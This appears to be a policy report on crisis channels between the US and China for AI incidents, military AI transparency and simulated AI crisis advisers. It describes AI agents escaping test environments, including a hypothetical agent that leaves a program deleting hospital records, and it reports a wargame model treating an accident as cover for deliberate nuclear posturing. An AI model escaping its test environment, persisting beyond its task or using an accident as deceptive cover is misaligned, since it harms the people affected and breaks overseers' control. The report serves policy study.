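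Elmgren and Koh propose a channel between the United States and China alone. Civilian agencies would run it, and neither side would have to use it. It would carry technical facts about malfunctions, loss of control, misuse by non-state groups and theft by third parties. Accusations, intelligence and arguments about AI policy would go through other channels. Elmgren and Koh prefer the word "notification" to "reporting", because "reporting" sounds like a legal duty.

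The channel would have three tiers, based on the Frontier Model Forum's distinction between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, which Elmgren and Koh draw on. Information sharing is continuous and meant to prevent harm, while incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority. For example, Washington might send Beijing monthly notes about newly discovered ways for agents to escape test environments. If an agent did escape, Washington would notify Beijing, and engineers from both countries would then work together to stop it. The regular notes matter because they keep the channel "operationally warm", as Elmgren and Koh put it.

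In September 2026 the institute published a plan by Godek and Elmgren for a larger body, the US-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue. It would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group, with subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists under it. Elmgren also co-wrote the plan for the notification line, which needs the definitions and procedures that the dialogue would write.

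Godek and Elmgren model the dialogue on the 1998 maritime agreement between the US and Chinese defence ministries. They argue that the two countries can keep such talks going if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. The maritime talks are a mixed precedent, because China cancelled them after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, though they later resumed.

Ruhl, writing for the legal-affairs site Lawfare in 2024, would accept either a dedicated AI hotline or an explicit agreement to discuss AI on the existing lines. Either would cover both military and civilian systems. Adding AI to an existing line would be quick and cheap, but the line's faults would remain, including the 48 hours' notice for a call on the Defense Telephone Link. Ruhl also suggests an agreement modelled on the 1971 US-Soviet accord on nuclear accidents. It could require each government to announce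 major AI training runs and the deployment of new AI-enabled military systems. That is a lot to ask, since a rival could learn something about a laboratory's plans from notice of a training run.

*The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, calls for a standing channel specifically for national-security incidents. Leaders could use it to find out whether an alarming signal reflected official policy, a machine error or malicious manipulation. The paper warns about AI that advises commanders. In crises simulated by its authors' team, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10 percent of the time. Elmgren and Koh's civilian line isn't designed for incidents involving such AI.

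CATALINK is meant to solve the separate problem of physically getting a message through. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has been developing the idea since 2019, when Stanford University co-hosted a workshop that Technology for Global Security (2024) summarises. CATALINK would use a mesh network, in which devices relay messages to one another and route them around any that fail. It would always be on, link several nuclear-armed states, and back up their two-way hotlines rather than replace them.

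CATALINK is still a concept. *Strengthening Nuclear Crisis Communications* (Steins, 2025) reports that engineers and officials at a 2024 workshop wanted common technical standards, relay points spread across many places, and advice from Russian and Chinese engineers so that the Russian and Chinese governments would trust the equipment. Such a network could be valuable if an AI-driven cyberattack disabled ordinary communications, but it would not have made China's defence minister take Austin's call in 2023. Kelly and colleagues, at the same institute, emphasise making a habit of talking before the first AI crisis.

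### When to send a warning

If governments wait until they have confirmed serious harm, most warnings will arrive too late to limit it, but if they report every oddity, the receiver will stop reading. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. Three kinds of event would trigger a response immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm: an AI system helping someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control. In these cases there is little time to intervene, the damage could be severe and permanent, and nobody can see both the cause and the effects. The World Health Organization similarly requires governments to report even one case of smallpox.

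For other incidents, officials would check whether several small events share a cause, rate the severity of the harm on a five-level scale, and ask whether the harm is irreversible or spreading across borders. They would then escalate the case, send a milder alert or do nothing. A near miss could justify an alert if it revealed a weakness that other developers probably share.

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents. They escalated five, sent alerts for two and discarded three. They sent only an alert about an autonomous agent that pursued its own strategy, and they discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. They also discarded a case of military AI targeting, because existing rules put military systems out of scope. Since the researchers wrote the criteria and picked the incidents themselves, the exercise shows where the criteria are hard to apply better than it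 shows how often they would work.

A duty officer must be able to tell, at any hour, whether an incident meets the threshold for a warning. European banks already have measurable triggers for computer failures, such as more than 100,000 affected clients, over 24 hours of disruption, or effects in two or more EU countries. The only threshold Bessent has mentioned for the US-China channel, "serious", is much vaguer. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for sending a notice and a common idea of how to respond, one government could still mistake a technical fault for an attack.

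The best threshold also depends on the purpose. Gomez and colleagues wanted to find incidents that countries must contain together. For preventing misattribution, whose computers the agent has entered may matter more than how much damage it has done. Suppose, with invented figures, that American developers detect 2,000 escapes a year, of which 20 reach a Chinese system and two do serious damage there. Reporting every escape would mean more than five messages a day, while waiting for serious damage would mean two a year, both late. Reporting each intrusion into a Chinese system would mean about one message every two and a half weeks, few enough for staff to read carefully but enough to keep them in practice.

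Any threshold that relies on developers would miss some incidents. Gomez and Machado note in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that some state-run influence campaigns left no sign in any developer's systems, and that only intelligence agencies and journalists found them.

### Who should run the line

Elmgren and Koh want civilian hosts because military contacts are especially likely to break down in a political dispute. The record only partly supports this, since China suspended civilian climate talks as well as military talks in 2022.

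A civilian host also adds a step when the incident is military. A warning about a drone near a Chinese ship would have to go from the State Department to the foreign ministry in Beijing and then to the fleet. Godek and Elmgren would therefore adapt the defence lines for incidents involving military AI in the physical world. Some incidents would not clearly belong to either line, such as a fault in a commercial model that both hospitals and warships use. The simplest rule might be that staff on either line accept any warning and pass it on.

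The people at each end of a warning channel need technical knowledge and some authority. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want delegations to the AI talks to pair senior officials with technical experts, citing the 2024 Geneva meeting, which stalled. According to Geopolitechs, at least four other Chinese agencies supported the foreign ministry there, including the science ministry and the Cyberspace Administration. If a duty officer had to consult all of them before replying, an urgent notice could go unanswered for days.

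As an alternative, Elmgren and Koh suggest that China's Cyberspace Administration lead. Its staff understand the technology, are close to the top leadership, and could pass a notice to engineers without first sending it up the political chain. Because the agency is also an organ of the Communist Party, Elmgren and Koh would have it take part under its state title. Asia Society points out a different weakness on the American side, where agency leaders change with each administration, which is a reason to staff that end with career officials.

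### Promises, members and exclusions

A voluntary channel is easier to agree on than a binding one. Elmgren and Koh fear that China might ask for concessions in return for joining, as it has with earlier arrangements, and think the best protection is for both governments to feel similarly exposed to AI accidents. But if warnings are voluntary, the receiver can infer very little from silence. A binding duty would not necessarily help, because the 1971 accord was binding and each side could still decide for itself that a false alarm had posed no risk of war. Governments could instead keep warnings voluntary but promise to acknowledge any warning within an hour.

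Expectations for anything more ambitious are low. For *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, ChinaTalk polled veterans of official US-China talks and participants in unofficial ones about twelve possible topics for an AI safety dialogue. The veterans of official talks gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress, one of them nuclear risk. MacCarthy and Schonander also advise a modest exchange of technical practice, with chip export controls not up for negotiation.

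A channel between only the United States and China would require fewer officials to agree, and those two countries build most of the leading models. But an American AI agent running on a server in a fourth country can do damage in Australia. A global channel would need a host, and governments are already competing over who that should be. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes China's ambition to build alternative institutions for governing AI. Elmgren and Koh would begin with two members and leave room for more.

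They would also exclude clearly adversarial incidents that a government has attributed to a state. Otherwise officials would fill the line with accusations, as happened when Washington used its cyber link with Moscow to complain about election interference in 2016. But an accident may look like a state attack to its victim. If Beijing had already blamed American intelligence for the hospital intrusion, a strict exclusion would close the line just when the United States needed it to explain. It would be safer to ban accusations from the line but let either government explain an incident, whatever the other believes about it.

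### A hypothetical warning, hour by hour

The following hypothetical case continues the hospital example and assumes that Washington and Beijing have a working channel like the one Elmgren and Koh propose. In a similar but milder real case, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face during a test. CISS, Tsinghua University's centre for international security, has cited that incident as a reason for the two countries to keep talking.

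**At 10 p.m. on a Tuesday in January, Washington time (11 a.m. on Wednesday in Beijing),** an alarm at an American company shows that an agent in an internal test is connecting to outside computers. Engineers stop the agent at 10:15, then discover that it has left a program running on a rented server in a third country and that this program is deleting patient records at hospitals in one Chinese province.

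**10:50 p.m.** The company calls the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This is the first place the warning could stall, because no federal rule clearly requires the call and the company's lawyers may want to wait until the engineers understand the cause.

**At 11:30 p.m.,** an analyst from the centre, a State Department duty officer and a company engineer decide whether to notify Beijing. Patients are in danger, so the case meets Elmgren and Koh's definition. The loss of control would have justified a warning under Gomez and colleagues' criteria even before anyone knew about the hospitals.

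Chinese ministers will most want to know whether an American agency ordered the intrusion. The duty officer would like to write that none did, but saying so honestly requires asking the intelligence agencies and the military's cyber command. This could be the slowest step, because an agency with an unrelated secret operation in the same network may refuse to discuss it, and officials may then argue about whether any denial would be true. The officer therefore sends what the engineers have established and leaves the government's assurance for a later message.

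**Midnight.** The first notice goes out:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Time | Alarm at 10 p.m. Tuesday in Washington, 11 a.m. Wednesday in Beijing; the damage may have begun earlier |
| Systems affected | Patient records at hospitals in one province; possibly others |
| Known for certain | An American company's AI agent broke in during an internal test |
| Probable | The agent went beyond its instructions |
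| Unknown | The number of hospitals, and whether their backups are intact |
| Steps taken | The company stopped the agent at 10:15 p.m.; a program that it left on a rented server is still running |
| Help asked | Block the attached server address, keep the hospitals' logs and confirm receipt |
| Next message | By 2 a.m. Washington time, even if nothing has changed |

Stating how certain each fact is keeps one error from discrediting the rest of the message. If the notice had stated as certain that the agent had stopped, while hospital technicians could see records disappearing, Chinese officials might have concluded that the whole message was a lie. Giving the time of the next message also keeps a two-hour gap from looking suspicious.

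**12:10 a.m.** A duty officer in Beijing confirms receipt without comment. If the officer needed permission even for that, Washington might wait 12 hours, as it did in 2001. American officials would not know whether anyone had blocked the server.

**2 a.m.** The second message describes the flaw the agent used and the commands its program sends. An hour later, engineers from both countries join a call. The Chinese side asks for the agent's full logs, but the company offers only an extract because the rest would reveal how it trains the model. The hospitals are reluctant to show an American company how weak their defences were. Either objection could end the cooperation, though neither side needs the other's secrets to stop the program.

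**5 a.m.** Police in the third country shut down the server. Their government is not a member of the channel, so American diplomats had to contact it separately, and they might have failed if it had been a public holiday there. In a third message, the United States tells Beijing that the program has stopped and asks the hospitals to confirm it.

In the following weeks, the two governments exchange updates and then a final account. According to the Future of Life Institute, the EU's code of practice calls for companies to submit a final report within 60 days of resolving an incident, covering the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective actions. The governments could use the same timetable. The American account should also correct any errors in the first notice. By now the danger has passed and patients' families may be suing, so lawyers on both sides have good reasons to delay.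 Godek and Elmgren's dialogue would at least provide a scheduled meeting at which someone has to present the account.

The Chinese side could also notice an incident first. After the Medicare break-in, OpenAI took up to 54 days to record what had happened, and hospital staff would notice missing records much sooner. A Chinese duty officer should therefore be able to send a question, with the time of the intrusion and the address it came from. The American officer could then ask the developers to check their logs. Used this way, the line would also help find incidents that no company has yet discovered.

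### What the warning would change

In this hypothetical case, the warning's most important effect is that ministers in Beijing hear of a probable accident at lunchtime instead of spending the day investigating an attack. The warning also limits the damage. If the program reaches four more hospitals an hour, technicians who block its server at 12:30 a.m. instead of waiting for the police at 5 a.m. spare 18 hospitals. Developers in both countries can then check their own test environments for the same weakness, so that another company's agent does not repeat the accident.

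None of this would restrain a government that meant to attack. That government would stay silent or send a false notice, so the ministers would need some way to check what they were told. Some failures would also happen too fast for officials to keep up. The notice in the example took two hours. If the program had erased all the records in four minutes, the notice would have arrived too late to help any hospital, though it could still have influenced the decision to retaliate.

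Governments could save perhaps an hour by letting duty officers send a first notice without asking a superior. That would still be too slow in Ruhl's scenario, in which an AI system accumulates money and probes infrastructure. Only automatic controls inside the developer's own systems, such as the one that lets OpenAI halt a job within 35 seconds, come close to the necessary speed.

### Wider routes

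Two duty officers would find it easier to exchange notices if their countries already described incidents in the same way. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out a common reporting form for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. They collected 88 candidate items from four existing databases and classification schemes and kept 29. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The severity scale runs from a hazard, which could plausibly lead to harm, to a disaster.

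The OECD wrote the form so that countries could learn from one another's incidents, and it would need changes for an emergency. The date, the country and the steps taken are optional, although a foreign minister would want them first. The form has no item for how sure the sender is or what help they want. It has one for how to reproduce the incident, which a government would hesitate to tell a rival. Elmgren and Koh suggest the form as one basis for a US-China template, along with work by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that has defined standard components for incident reports. China does not belong to the OECD and may prefer a form that its officials helped to write.

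National AI institutes offer a more technical route. The United States, Britain, Japan, the EU and others launched a network of them in November 2024, mainly for joint testing and research. Staff at the institutes could recognise a flaw in a model and explain it to colleagues they already know, but they have no authority over a military response. China was not a founding member. Its closest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of existing Chinese institutions. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) expect the association's handling of domestic challenges and geopolitical tensions to shape discussions of AI risk in China and abroad. A direct link between the association and the American centre would help engineers exchange technical findings, though the association might need a ministry's approval to discuss an ongoing incident.

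Britain has proposed the broadest agreement. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 countries to agree during Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out its four parts: people could tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts could check developers' work, and AI would serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

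Under the Compact, developers would have to report to governments and the public. This would strengthen the link between a company and its own government, where most of the delay in the Medicare warning occurred, but it would not create a new channel between states. The G20 could be a place to add one because it includes both the United States and China, but in Shenzhen, only days before Burnham spoke, Trump opposed global AI rules. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December. Burnham has not yet said how quickly developers would have to report, or whether a government that receives a report would have to pass it on to a country in danger.

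## Openness about military AI before a crisis

The most detailed plans for an AI incident channel leave military systems to the defence lines. Officers using those lines would have to explain AI systems that the other side knows little about. Armed forces already rely on such systems. Wang (2026), in *Could military AI use be on the agenda*, reports that the US military used AI more extensively against Iran this year than in any earlier war. One system, Maven, analysed data from many sources and recommended possible operations.

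### Why a rival cannot read military AI

An analyst can count missile launchers in a satellite photograph but can't see the software on which an AI-enabled weapon's behaviour depends. Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, says that a hacking tool may be on both civilian and military networks, and that a drone that uses AI looks the same as one that doesn't. According to *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a study by the Center for a New American Security in Washington, outsiders can hardly tell an autonomous weapon from a remotely piloted one. A software update could turn one into the other overnight.

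Outsiders may not know how a weapon worked even after it has been used in combat. In 2021 a UN report described a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya as a lethal autonomous weapon. Shoker and colleagues write that this description caused a long controversy, because people and software share control of such systems in ways that are hard to reconstruct.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), argue that as military strength depends more on software, governments may find it harder to judge who is stronger. Such ignorance can close Fearon's bargaining range. They accept that AI could also make this judgement easier, because it helps intelligence services collect and analyse information. But better sensors would probably reveal more about where a rival's drones are than about the rules those drones follow.

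Speed is a separate difficulty. Chinese scholars write of a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans of "hyperwar", where combat is too fast for people to control. If two groups of drones fought for ten seconds, their commanders might need hours to work out from the logs who fired first, and they might not feel able to wait. The 2024 CNAS study argues that in naval missile warfare, the side that first attacks effectively is likely to win.

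Other states can also mistake a malfunction for a deliberate act. As Sisson points out in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, they see only what a machine does, whether the cause was a technical failure or a government's decision. A machine can also work perfectly and still do something its commander never wanted. A human captain can follow an instruction like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but Horowitz and Scharre doubted that AI could interpret such broad guidance. Language models have become much better at this since 2021, but many autonomous vehicles still run on fixed rules. If a vessel followed a bad rule, its government would have to explain that nothing broke and nobody intended the result, and a rival could fairly object that somebody wrote the rule.

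The way people use and trust military systems adds to the confusion. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Shoker and colleagues recount that the commander of a nearby ship, the *Sides*, correctly judged that the plane was civilian but kept quiet because he thought the *Vincennes* had the better identification system. Iran's government called the attack deliberate. To judge from outside whether it was, the government would have needed to know how American crews used the system and how far they trusted it.

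### AI advisers in simulated crises

Governments have not published the advice AI systems gave them in real crises, so researchers have tested commercial language models in simulated ones. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an influential early study, tested five models, running each ten times in each of three scenarios. In each run, eight copies of the same model each governed an imaginary country for 14 simulated days. Each day they chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack, and could message one another.

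Rivera and colleagues scored each action from −2 for calming a dispute to 60 for nuclear escalation. In the situation with no initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. No model became significantly calmer over the two weeks in any situation. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat chose nuclear attack in about 0.2% of their actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did. The rate was about 7% for a version of GPT-4 that lacked the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm. In some runs, the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, and they found no pattern that would predict these jumps. A rival is unlikely to foresee such a jump if the model's own operators cannot.

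Those models are now very old. Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer ones for *AI Arms and Influence*, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides moved at the same time, each announcing what it intended to do and then privately choosing what it would do. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or escalated further in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. The models could make concessions or surrender, but none did.

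GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. A military that had tested it only in open-ended games would have thought it cautious.

Payne also built accidents into the games. Occasionally the software replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told. This happened at least once in 86% of games. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because an accident escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2. Sometimes a model treated its own accident as useful. Claude reasoned that one "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". An adviser that reasons this way might recommend against a warning that would make both countries safer. The rival would also have had some reason to doubt an explanation of the accident, since the models' announcements matched their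 actions only about 70% of the time.

The CSIS proposal for a channel on national-security incidents draws on two larger studies. Both asked models multiple-choice questions instead of having them play a game. In the first, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) varied the countries in 400 scenarios to produce 66,473 questions for seven models. Qwen2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small Llama model recommended significantly more escalation than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models often gave China and Russia less aggressive advice than they gave the United States and Britain.

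The second study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), tested eight models on 151 nuclear policy scenarios. It varied the country and the wording and repeated every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. Half the scenarios were crises in which the model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time, but they recommended nuclear threats 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model.

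This contradicts the CSIS article from May 2026, which gave a figure of more than 10% for DeepSeek. The figures may come from different versions of the study, since the article described seven models and the August paper tested eight. The August figure is safer to use because the team released its scenarios, prompts and answers. The article also singled out Chinese models as dangerous. In the August results, the Chinese models GLM and DeepSeek chose nuclear options most often, but ERNIE, also Chinese, chose them least.

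The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer all five times to only 43% of the crisis questions. On 42% of the questions, DeepSeek recommended a nuclear option on some tries and a non-nuclear one on others. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because some countries' real strategies rely more heavily on nuclear threats.

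Payne's results look far worse than the benchmark's partly because of how he counted. He counted games in which a model used nuclear weapons at least once, and his games averaged about 16 turns. A model that used them on 2% of turns, independently each time, would use them at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games (1 − 0.98<sup>16</sup>). To reach Payne's figures, it would have to use them on roughly 6% to 12% of turns. The rest of the gap is probably because the models in his games could lose outright and faced an opponent who hit back.

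### What the simulations can and cannot show

These experiments are good evidence that a model's caution in one setting may not carry over to another. They cannot show how often Maven, or whatever system China's armed forces use, would recommend an attack. A deployed system has its own instructions, documents and tools, and officers may ignore what it recommends. Newer models have also replaced most of those in these studies.

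The benchmark also did not let models recommend a private message to the other side or ask for more information before deciding, the choices that matter most for a warning channel. When the team let models reject the listed options in a small sample of arms-control questions, 14 of 24 answers did so, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. Some of the apparent aggression in such tests may therefore result from the limited options.

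Few studies compare AI models with people. Jensen and colleagues make no such comparison, but they cite a US-China wargame by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. In another wargame, cited in their 2025 paper, AI did not necessarily lead to escalation. Comparisons with people are also limited because people differ from one another and wargame participants know that nobody will die.

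### What states could disclose

In August 2023, OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab published the results of a workshop on confidence-building measures for AI. Staff from rival AI companies took part alongside academics and others. The measures they discussed included hotlines, incident sharing, documents describing what a model can do, labels for AI-generated content, joint exercises and shared tests. Participants could not settle what would count as an incident or how to ensure reports were accurate. They focused mainly on general-purpose models, and most proposals specific to weapons come from other sources.

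**Human control of nuclear weapons.** Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will decide whether to use these weapons. These declarations don't disclose which software detects a launch, compares the options or drafts the advice that reaches a president. Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications*, argues that AI enters these systems at many points, so human control of the launch decision addresses only part of the problem.

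Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, replying to Sisson, adds that the human role is often little more than formal approval. A government could address this doubt without exposing its codes. For example, it could say how long an officer has to reject a machine's recommendation and what independent information the officer sees, though rivals would still have to trust that its account was true.

**Testing practices.** Kahl suggests that the two militaries exchange their principles and procedures for testing AI, but not the code. CSIS proposes that both countries test any AI that supports nuclear or crisis decisions before deploying it, checking for a bias towards escalation, invented facts and vulnerability to manipulation. Exchanging procedures would show each country how careful its rival is without revealing how the rival's systems performed.

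Judging by the simulations, the most useful details to share would be routine ones, such as how many times testers repeated each question and whether they added a deadline. Without them, a statement that a system "passed its escalation test" means little to a rival. But sharing such details can also help an enemy. One who learns that testers never tried a radar in heavy rain, for example, could attack in that weather. Shoker and colleagues also warn that adversaries may exaggerate or understate what their models can do, and that outsiders cannot easily check these claims.

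In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, especially at sea and in the air, to reduce accidental escalation and make it clearer how far people had intended a machine's actions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* also suggests such an agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement. The idea was still at an early stage when a charity gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether it was feasible. One participant at the resulting workshop guessed that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before, according to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*.

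Suppose an uncrewed American vessel loses its link and heads for its base by the shortest route, which takes it close to a Chinese destroyer. Under such an agreement, the vessel would have to keep a minimum distance and show that it had lost contact. Both navies would keep their records, and officers would review them at a yearly meeting. The Chinese navy would learn how the vessel behaves near other ships, which it could largely have observed anyway, but not how the vessel finds targets.

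The older naval rules worked partly because captains could use their judgement and admirals could punish them. A program can't be punished, so when one makes a mistake, the yearly meeting would have to establish that somebody had corrected it. Predictable machines are also easy to exploit. If every uncrewed vessel gives way at 500 metres, a hostile captain can force one to go wherever he wants by approaching it.

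The 2024 CNAS study recommends standard signals for uncrewed craft, including one to show that operators have lost control. Navies could build on existing signals. Under international rules, a ship that cannot manoeuvre shows two red lights at night or two black balls by day, and American air traffic controllers have a transponder code for drones that have lost the link to their operators. Such signals reach nearby crews directly, without the delay of sending a message through two capitals.

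If a drone is marked as uncrewed, the other side may be less afraid of it but also less careful around it. In March 2023 a Russian military aircraft harassed and collided with an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed. The pilot might have kept further away from a plane with a crew. A navy might also be tempted to signal falsely that it had lost control of a drone, as an excuse to send it close to a rival's fleet. If this happened often, rivals would stop believing the signal, even in a real emergency.

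**No-go areas.** Governments could agree to keep armed uncrewed systems out of certain waters or airspace. A major advantage is that nobody needs to know how a drone's software works, because any armed drone inside the area breaks the rule. But the other side still has to know that the drone is armed, which may be hard to see. The rule also reveals which places a government most wants to protect. It would help most in areas such as the Taiwan Strait, where neither Washington nor Beijing wants to imply that the other has a right to set limits.

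India and China offer a mixed precedent. They had agreed to restrict forces and weapons along their disputed border, yet their soldiers fought there in 2020, with deaths on both sides. CNAS thinks the agreements may have kept the death toll down, because the soldiers fought with fists and clubs instead of guns. Since then, both sides have regularly broken the agreements.

**Notice of exercises.** Kahl proposes that each side announce exercises with drone swarms and other autonomous systems, then share the safety lessons afterwards. Sun would also have them announce new deployments and hold joint crisis simulations. An announcement can give the date and place of an exercise without revealing the tactics being practised. Notice would be easy to introduce because the two militaries already have a memorandum on announcing major activities. It works best in calm periods, since a suspicious rival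 may still take precautions, as some Soviet forces did during Able Archer.

CNAS doubts that any of these measures would stop a state that had decided to escalate. It also warns that negotiations can reduce trust, and that during a crisis a broken promise can become a reason to retaliate. It suggests first extending the existing US-China rules on air and sea encounters to uncrewed craft. If Beijing refused, the United States could adopt some of the rules alone. Chinese captains would then at least know how an American drone was supposed to behave and could check whether it did.

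### Where the international texts stand

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. It calls on states to follow international law and guard against accidents and unintended escalation. The first version also committed them to human control over nuclear use, but the United States removed that commitment before opening the text for signature that November. In May 2026, CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* counted 54 supporters besides the United States, while *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* gives a total of 60.

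A separate series of summits, called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), has produced three non-binding texts:

| Text | States supporting it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 55 to 60 | Yes | No |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | 45 | No | No |

Support has fallen since Seoul. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the February 2026 summit in Spain signed the declaration on the day. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 signatories, including Britain, France and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons. Tension between the United States and its European allies made some governments hesitate, Waldersee reports in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). RSIS (2026), a school of international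 studies in Singapore, thinks it is unclear whether there will be a fourth summit.

The text has 20 principles, including robust testing and human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. According to Dawn, it also calls for states to share information about how they oversee military AI "where consistent with national security". That condition lets each government decide how much to tell its rivals.

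A United Nations resolution on military AI has drawn wider support. The Netherlands and South Korea proposed it, and the General Assembly adopted it in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2. The United States and China voted for it, and Russia and North Korea voted against. The resolution affirms that international law applies to military AI and asks governments for their views, but it does not require disclosure.

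In late 2025, more than 110 states supported a resolution on AI in nuclear command. The United States and Russia voted against it, although both have said that humans will control their nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed governments seem more willing to state this principle themselves than to accept wording from other countries.

### What Chinese and American analysts want first

Chinese analysts tend to begin with the political relationship. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, describes the AI rivalry as a security dilemma and thinks rebuilding basic trust is "the only viable path forward". She complains that the United States keeps widening its definition of national security to hold back China's technology. She proposes that the two countries define the areas where they cannot cooperate, stop expanding those areas, and work together on less sensitive subjects such as safety principles. Sun wants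 agreement on which military uses are strictly off limits, restraint in what he calls an "intelligentized arms race", and eventually international law.

Qi, of Peking University, worries that AI may help the stronger side find the other's nuclear forces, and that a country afraid of losing its forces may feel pressure to use them first. Because China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, detailed disclosures could look more dangerous to Beijing than to Washington. Qi also wants major powers to develop rules through the UN. This is China's official position, and it helps explain why China has not joined the American declaration.

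American analysts more often start with specific systems and procedures. In their CNAS article, Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler want experts from both governments to work out what human control of nuclear weapons means in practice, then extend the talks to conventional weapons. They ask what should happen when an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target, or when one country's autonomous ship hits another's. They also present the talks as a way to show strength and deter China, and urge vigilance because of China's record on earlier promises. A Chinese reader could easily see this as confirming Xiao's complaint.

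The two groups' proposals are most similar on what to do after an accident. Qi wants a narrow channel to establish whether an AI-related anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", without trying to settle blame. The first message would resemble the notice in the hospital example, but the sender would also state how confident they are about who was responsible and list any signs of forgery. Kahl similarly proposes standard procedures for when a military AI system has unintended effects, and a shared list of the ways such systems fail. Sun would add technical checks to the crisis channels, so that the officer receiving a message can tell a real malfunction from a hostile act.

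## What makes a warning believable, and what openness costs

An officer who wants to check a rival's account of a malfunction needs facts about the system that failed, and the rival may have good reasons to hide them. Arms-control negotiators have faced the same conflict between verification and secrecy for a century. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this conflict is the main obstacle to agreements that limit weapons.

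### The transparency-security trade-off

Like wars, arms races waste resources that rivals could have saved by agreeing on the likely result in advance. The usual explanation for why they don't agree is that each side fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state could remove the fear by letting foreign inspectors go wherever they liked. States refuse because an inspector looking for banned weapons also sees other things, such as weak points in a base's defences.

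An agreement therefore has to let the inspecting state see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that it would rather attack the inspected state than honour the agreement.

Some invented numbers illustrate the model's first requirement. Suppose that keeping an agreement is worth 10 to a state. In each period, arming in secret would take resources worth 1 and have a one-in-ten chance of success. Success would be worth 65 more to the state than being caught and having the agreement collapse. Before counting the loss of the agreement, an attempt to arm is therefore worth 0.1 × 65 − 1 = 5.5. But the state loses the agreement's value of 10 if it succeeds, because the rival then sees the new weapons, and also if inspectors catch an unfinished attempt. If inspectors catch an unfinished attempt with probability t, the expected loss is (0.1 + 0.9t) × 10. This outweighs the gain of 5.5 only if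 inspectors catch more than half of all unfinished attempts.

Suppose that inspectors must visit 10 sites to catch that many. If visiting more than six would teach the rival enough to make an attack worthwhile, no number of visits meets both requirements, and the states arm. If the limit were 15 sites, they could agree on any number of visits from 10 to 15.

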